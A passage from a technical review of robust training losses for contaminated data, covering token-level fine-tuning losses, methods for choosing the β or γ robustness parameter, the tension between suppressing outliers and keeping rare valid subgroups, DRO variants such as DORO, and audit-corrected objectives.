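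Reading a sample of the least likely tokens in a fine-tuning dataset is a quick way to see what most of them are. Typing errors and broken formatting are reasons to use a filter or a loss that reduces their weight. Technical terms, new facts and unfamiliar reasoning steps are reasons to use likelihood. If both kinds are common, a teacher or a set of checked examples can supply the information that p lacks.

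### Effects on answers and on internal features

Nearly all of these scores measure what the model writes. A loss can change its output without making its internal features better or worse, for instance by making the model more decisive. The best fit under −p puts all the probability on the most common continuation, and the results show signs of this. With Qwen3-4B and correct solutions of medium length, −p raised average accuracy from 42.8% to 44.1% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 69.6% to 62.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that taking the weights from the frozen model instead of the current one raised this measure by 14.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

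Wang, Liu and colleagues describe one of their tests as a check on representations. They fine-tuned a model on mathematics and tested it on medical questions, where it scored 45.4% with DEFT, 44.1% with −p and 43.1% with likelihood. The model kept more of its ability to answer such questions with DEFT and −p than with likelihood, but the scores depend on the output layer as well as the features.

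*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares hidden states, the vectors inside the network, before and after fine-tuning. Its method adds a penalty to the likelihood loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. The penalty discourages changes along the main directions of each pretrained weight matrix, and the method preserved the original model's hidden states better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The paper also tests a loss with the same gradient as −p. On general benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.1% before fine-tuning, 53.7% after fine-tuning with that loss, and 52.7% after fine-tuning with the likelihood loss. However, these scores measure the model's answers, not its hidden states.

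Other studies measure features but vary something else. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on correct and on wrong solutions had nearly identical late-layer features, while linear CKA between the original model and the one trained on correct solutions was only 0.38. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures how far features move for people, places and other entities absent from the fine-tuning data. The average cosine distance from the original features reached about 0.11 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.05 under self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions. In a 32-billion-parameter model, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that CKA with the original stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer, so checking only the early layers would miss most of the change.

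Fine-tuning causes drift even on clean data, so drift alone does not show damage. Repeating the earlier contamination test with each fine-tuning loss, and scoring the frozen features at several layers, would distinguish the two.

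## Setting the robustness parameter without discarding rare valid examples

Every robust objective has a parameter to set, such as β, γ, q or a trimming fraction. Too small a value leaves outliers with much of their influence, while too large a value also discards valid samples, starting with the rare ones. Values from other work rarely transfer. For example, β = 0.3 suited several regression networks, while VAEs for images needed 0.01 or less.

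### Raising the parameter in steps

The following procedure works for most of the robust losses described so far.

1. Train with the ordinary loss, using several random seeds. Keep the finished models as a baseline, and save a copy from early in training, before the network has memorised individual outliers.
2. Starting from the early copy, raise the parameter in small steps, such as β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, as in the warm start for the γ-cross entropy.
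3. At each step, plot the sample weights and compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².
4. Look at a few hundred of the samples with the lowest weights and sort them into bad, valid and unclear.
5. Keep the smallest value beyond which the score on clean validation data stops improving. Score each known subgroup separately.

The effective sample size shows whether a loss is discarding more data than it should. For a well-fitted normal distribution and β = 0.5, it is 94% of the number of samples if the data are clean and 90% if 5% are distant outliers. A value of 60% would mean the loss is discarding much more than outliers, or that the model fits badly. In step 4, the warning sign is that valid samples make up a growing share of those that have just lost their weight.

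The smallest β that works at one contamination rate can fail at a higher one. In the test where Ghosh and Jana contaminated both inputs and targets, β = 0.1 did well with 20% outliers, but with 30% its error was 18 times as large. With β = 0.3, the error rose only from 0.0065 to 0.008. If the contamination rate is uncertain, the next larger value of β is safer.

For a trimmed loss, the natural choice is to set the threshold from the contamination rate, ε. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) keeps samples whose loss is below the 1 − ε quantile, so with 5% flipped labels it skips the 5% of samples with the highest losses. This rule requires an estimate of ε and discards that fraction of samples even if the data are clean. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* instead treats each weight as the probability that a sample is not an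 outlier, and adjusts the threshold during training. Its method recovered a three-dimensional scene with 80% of the training pixels corrupted. Both methods identify outliers only by their loss.

### Why validation on contaminated data misleads

Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of outliers. In the Gaussian example, the maximum likelihood fit has an average loss on such data 0.5 nats lower than the robust fit. Choosing the robustness parameter by this score would therefore select maximum likelihood.

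Choosing β by comparing values of the robust objective doesn't work either. *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021) proves that the β-divergence objective, written as a score to maximise, rises with β whenever the model's densities are at most 1, so choosing the highest score would always select the largest β. For example, a sample with density 0.2 under a standard normal model scores −1.61 at β = 0, −0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.06 at β = 1, although the model is the same each time.

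A clean validation set avoids both problems, and it does not have to be large. With 400 checked samples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large benefit from the robust loss, but not to choose between β = 0.3 and β = 0.4.

If no clean data are available, the parameter can be chosen with a validation score that ignores the worst errors, such as the cross-validated score Ghosh and Jana used. On their three real datasets, the score was best at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, while β = 1 did little or no better than squared error. But such a score can hide harm to rare valid examples.

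### Published selection criteria

Statisticians have developed two main criteria for choosing β or γ without clean data. The older one, by Warwick and Jones, estimates the mean squared error of the fitted parameters as their estimated variance plus their squared distance from a pilot estimate, which stands in for the squared bias. The pilot is a robust fit, such as one with β = 0.5, and the result can depend on it. A later version repeats the calculation, using each selected estimate as the next pilot. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) uses this version for product life tests, with β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

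Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, propose a criterion that needs neither a pilot nor a variance formula. If D(y) is the robust score of an observation y, they choose the parameter that minimises the Hyvärinen score,

H = average over the data of [2D″(y) + D′(y)²],

where the derivatives are with respect to y. In the Gaussian example with the variance fixed at 1, H is about 18 at β = 0, −0.94 at β = 0.03, −0.90 at β = 0.1 and −0.52 at β = 0.5. The criterion selects about 0.03, because such a small β is enough to remove the influence of outliers as far away as 20.

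They tested the criteria on samples from a normal distribution with outliers 7 standard deviations too high, estimating both the mean and the variance. The last two columns give the error in the estimated mean relative to the error with the Hyvärinen choice.

| Outliers | Average β, Hyvärinen | Average β, repeated Warwick–Jones | Relative error, β = 0.1 | Relative error, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
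| 0% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 7.2 | 1.04 |

Choosing too small a β did far more harm here than choosing too large a β. However, these data contain no rare valid group, so a large β only loses some efficiency. The two criteria also gave practically the same errors, although the Hyvärinen score selected smaller values of β. On a classic set of speed-of-light measurements with two outliers, the Hyvärinen score selected 0.09 and the repeated Warwick–Jones method selected 0.23, but the fitted densities were almost identical.

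The Warwick–Jones criterion is hard to apply to a deep network because it requires the covariance matrix of all the parameters. The Hyvärinen score is more practical for regression networks, where it requires only derivatives with respect to the target. Ghosh and Jana suggest it for such networks but leave testing it to later work. For classifiers, Sugasawa and Yonekura propose replacing the derivatives with finite differences, but they have not tried this. *Robust Linear Mixed Models using Hierarchical Gamma-Divergence* (2024) adapts the score to choose γ for grouped data.

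### Signs of failure

A robust loss can fail even with a reasonable parameter value. These are the most common signs.

| Sign | What to check | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stalls early | Nearly all weights are close to zero | The untrained model fits every sample badly | Start from the ordinary loss |
| The model locks on to a minority cluster | The effective sample size is tiny, and the samples with high weights are all alike | A bad starting point | Train from several starts |
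| Features collapse | Features hardly vary between inputs, or a classifier always predicts one class | Samples lost their weight before the network learned to tell them apart | A smaller parameter or a longer warm start |
| The gain vanishes across seeds | The difference in means is smaller than its standard error | Chance | More seeds, or the ordinary loss |

In the Gaussian example, a model stuck at the outliers near 20 has an effective sample size of 5 out of 100. Comparing several starts requires using the same parameter value for all of them, because robust losses with different values are not comparable.

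### A rare valid group and a contaminant of the same size

The main objection to robust losses is that they depend only on how poorly the model fits each point. Suppose that 98% of the data follow a standard normal distribution, 1% belong to a valid subgroup at 5, and 1% are contaminants at −5. We fit a normal distribution with its variance fixed at 1. By symmetry, the fitted mean is 0, so both small clusters are the same distance from it.

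| β | Weight of a valid sample at 5 | Weight of a contaminant at −5 | Each cluster's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002% |

No value of β separates the two clusters. If the cluster at −5 were the valid one instead, the dataset would be the same, so no method that uses only these data can identify which cluster to keep. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, similarly calls mislabelled samples and useful samples from rare groups "statistically indistinguishable" at training time.

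The harm is also easy to miss, because getting a whole 1% subgroup wrong costs at most one percentage point of average accuracy.

In real data, changes in a sample's loss during training can sometimes also help distinguish valid examples from contaminants. In *Beyond Loss Values* (2026), difficult but correctly labelled samples and mislabelled ones had similar losses early in training. The losses of the correctly labelled samples then fell steadily, while those of the mislabelled ones moved erratically. This helps with random errors, but the loss on a coherent cluster of contaminants could fall as steadily as the loss on a valid subgroup.

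Another clue is how closely a sample resembles its neighbours in feature space. In *CLEANet*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) use it to weight samples for anomaly detection in time series. (With cosine similarity, their printed formula gives lower weights to samples that are more similar to their neighbours, the opposite of what they describe.) In the example, both clusters are equally compact, so this clue would not help either.

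### The case for fitting rare examples

Suppressing every poorly fitted sample can be worse than fitting them all. This follows from Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many datasets have a long tail of subgroups that appear only once or twice. If the label of such a sample is hard to infer from the rest of the data, the network can learn it only by memorising it. Feldman calls a label memorised if the model predicts it when trained with the sample but would be unlikely to when trained without it.

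Suppose a ten-class dataset has 1,000 subgroups with one sample each, and 80% of those samples have the right label. A model that memorises all of the labels gets 800 subgroups right on new data, while a model that ignores them and guesses at random gets about 100 right. In this simple case, memorising is better as long as more than 10% of the labels are correct.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support the theory. It adds that memorising errors may harm a model when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far some theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from combining what it has memorised from separate rare examples.

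Robust losses are still an option under this argument, but removing a sample can harm the model. The expected harm depends on how likely the sample is to be valid and how often similar inputs will occur in use.

### Raising the weight of high-loss samples

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the principle behind the earlier reading of InfoNCE, minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the "ambiguity set". It therefore gives poorly fitted samples more weight, whereas a robust loss gives them less. One common version, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss of the worst-fitting fraction α of the data. If every subgroup makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no subgroup's average loss can exceed this value, so lowering it protects all of them.

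Suppose a batch of 100 samples contains 98 ordinary samples with a loss of 0.1, one rare valid sample with a loss of 3 and one mislabelled sample with a loss of 8. With α = 10%, CVaR averages the ten highest losses, so the rare valid sample and the mislabelled one both get ten times their usual weight.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. In each batch, it drops the fraction ε of samples with the highest losses, then applies DRO to the rest. With ε = 1% in the example, it drops the mislabelled sample and still gives the rare valid one about ten times its usual weight. But if the valid sample had the higher loss, DORO would drop it and increase the weight of the mislabelled one, which is worse than using the ordinary loss. DORO therefore only works if contaminants usually have higher losses than rare valid samples.

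The next table shows percentage accuracy on the worst-scoring subgroup. The tasks were to predict reoffending (COMPAS), detect blond hair in photographs (CelebA) and detect toxic comments (CivilComments). χ²-DRO is another common version of DRO.

| Data | Ordinary loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
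| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

The clearest gain from DORO is for CVaR on CelebA. The gain for χ²-DRO there is 0.5 points, well within the uncertainty. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 with the ordinary loss.

On CelebA, with α fixed at 0.2, dropping only 0.5% of examples (ε = 0.5%) gave the best worst-group accuracy, and both average and worst-group accuracy fell when ε was too large. Zhai and colleagues chose all settings and models using validation data with known subgroups, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. DORO trains without subgroup labels, but tuning it well still requires some. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a smoother form of DRO.

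Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, provide stronger guarantees for simpler models. They treat contamination of the training data and changes at test time as separate problems. An adversary may replace a fraction ε of the training samples, and the test distribution may be any distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the clean one. Their algorithm uses a robust method to estimate the averages it needs. Its error is at most proportional to √ε, so four times as much contamination doubles the bound.

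The result covers generalised linear models with convex losses whose slope is bounded. It could apply to a logistic classifier on frozen features, but not to training the network that computes them. It also does not solve the problem of the two clusters, because the bound allows for the error from losing any fraction ε of the samples, including a valid subgroup of that size.

### Losses that estimate which samples are contaminated

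Instead of reducing the weight of every poorly fitted sample, a loss can include a model of the contamination. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, give a classifier two additional outputs: π(x), the probability that an input x has a contaminated label, and q(y|x), the distribution of contaminated labels. If p(y|x) is the usual prediction, the loss is

−log[(1 − π(x)) · p(y|x) + π(x) · q(y|x)],

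and the probability that a particular sample is contaminated is

π(x) · q(y|x) / [(1 − π(x)) · p(y|x) + π(x) · q(y|x)].

The gradient for the usual prediction is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 minus the probability of contamination. Suppose π is 0.1 and the usual prediction gives the recorded label "dog" a probability of 0.01. If q spreads contaminated labels evenly over ten classes, the probability of contamination is 53%. If the network has learned that cats are often mislabeled "dog", so that q is 0.9, the probability rises to 91%.

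The loss discourages the network from flagging every example as contaminated, because the probabilities in q must sum to 1. With a uniform q over ten classes, the loss on a label attributed entirely to contamination is at least 2.3 nats. Learning q weakens this protection, because the loss stays the same if we swap p with q and π with 1 − π. The loss alone therefore cannot determine which output describes the clean data.

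Leeney and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with labels flipped in fixed directions, such as cat to dog. With 40% of the labels in the affected classes flipped, it scored 81.4%, compared with 80.2% for generalised cross-entropy and 78.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. It also identified the direction of all four flips. Random labels contain no such pattern, and at a 60% noise rate the loss scored 83.4%, compared with 84.3% for generalised cross-entropy.

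Once more than half of the labels in a class are flipped, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and the estimated probabilities miss some of the flips. With 60% flipped, the score was 64.2%, barely above the 63.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. These experiments used fixed features from a network pretrained on other images, so they do not show whether the loss protects features during training. They also did not include rare valid subgroups, which the loss could treat as contamination.

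### Correcting the objective with an audited subset

Checking a small random sample of the data can show whether a rare cluster is valid, which a robust loss cannot determine by itself. Suppose a pool of 10,000 samples contains two clusters of 100 samples each, one valid and one contaminated. An audit of 1,000 samples would find about ten from each cluster, enough to show which is valid. With a smaller audit, the chance of finding no samples from a given 1% cluster is about 37% for 100 checks and 5% for 300.

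Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, use an audit to correct the training objective. An automatic classifier first gives every sample a score that estimates whether it is clean. The audit then measures how wrong the scores are. Suppose the scores for 10,000 samples add up to 5,000. The scores for 1,000 audited samples add up to 500, but only 400 of those samples are clean, so the scores overcount by 100. Each audited sample represents ten, so the corrected total is 5,000 − 10 × 100 = 4,000. This correction is right on average however poor the scores are, provided the audit is random and its labels are correct.

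They apply the correction to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. The MMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. A generator trained to minimise the corrected MMD learns to match the clean part of the data.

The main image test used a pool of 10,000 MNIST digits and other handwritten characters, of which 1,000 were audited. With ε = 0.6, the squared MMD between generated and clean test images was 0.0012, which is 21 times lower than without the correction. With ε = 0.8, it was 0.0037, which is 12 times lower. For comparison, a model given full information about which images were clean reached 0.00055.

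But at such high contamination rates, training only on the clean images from the audit also did well. The corrected objective had a lower test MMD than this simpler method only up to ε = 0.5. The results at 0.6 and 0.8 therefore show the value of the audit more than the value of the remaining 9,000 images.

Another test shows why overlap matters. Gligić and Farahi trained a network to predict the strength of concrete cured for 28 days, contaminated the data with concrete cured for at most 7 days, and hid the age from the network. The young concrete was weaker but otherwise looked ordinary, so its errors were moderate. With ε = 0.6, the test error was 0.76 for squared error, 0.77 for the Huber loss and 0.95 for Tukey's loss. The corrected objective reduced it to 0.58.

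The same correction would be risky with a likelihood. An audited contaminant with a score of 0.7 gets a total weight of 0.7 − 10 × 0.7 = −6.3. Since −log p has no upper limit, a model could then lower its objective indefinitely by making that sample less probable. MMD avoids this problem because its similarities are bounded. However, it compares all pairs of samples, which is slow for large datasets. Gligić and Farahi also have not tested their method systematically on high-dimensional data. For most networks, using the audited samples to choose the robustness parameter or to train a filter is simpler.

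### Matching the remedy to the contamination

| Contamination | First remedy to try | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are easy to recognise as wrong | Filter them out before training | The filter may remove rare valid inputs |
| Far-off inputs or extreme targets that are hard to filter | A β- or γ-divergence, or Tukey's loss for regression | The loss suppresses small valid subgroups |
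| Outliers in paired recordings | γ-cross entropy with a warm start | A large γ loses information |
| False positive pairs | Filtering for web-scale data; RINCE or SymNCE for small datasets | Both can reject difficult valid pairs |
| Random wrong labels | The ordinary loss for very large datasets; generalised cross-entropy for small ones | Slow learning of difficult classes |
| Wrong labels that follow a pattern | A loss that models the contamination | It fails once the wrong label is the more common one |
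| Unreliable tokens in fine-tuning data | Filtering, or −p if the model already knows the domain | The model may not learn new material |
| Contaminants that resemble valid data | A random audit, used to correct the objective or train a filter | The audit may be too small or contain errors |
| Outliers together with important rare subgroups | DORO, with subgroup labels for validation | It can drop valid samples with high losses |
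| No contamination, but poor results on rare subgroups | More data from those subgroups, or DRO | Undetected outliers gain weight |
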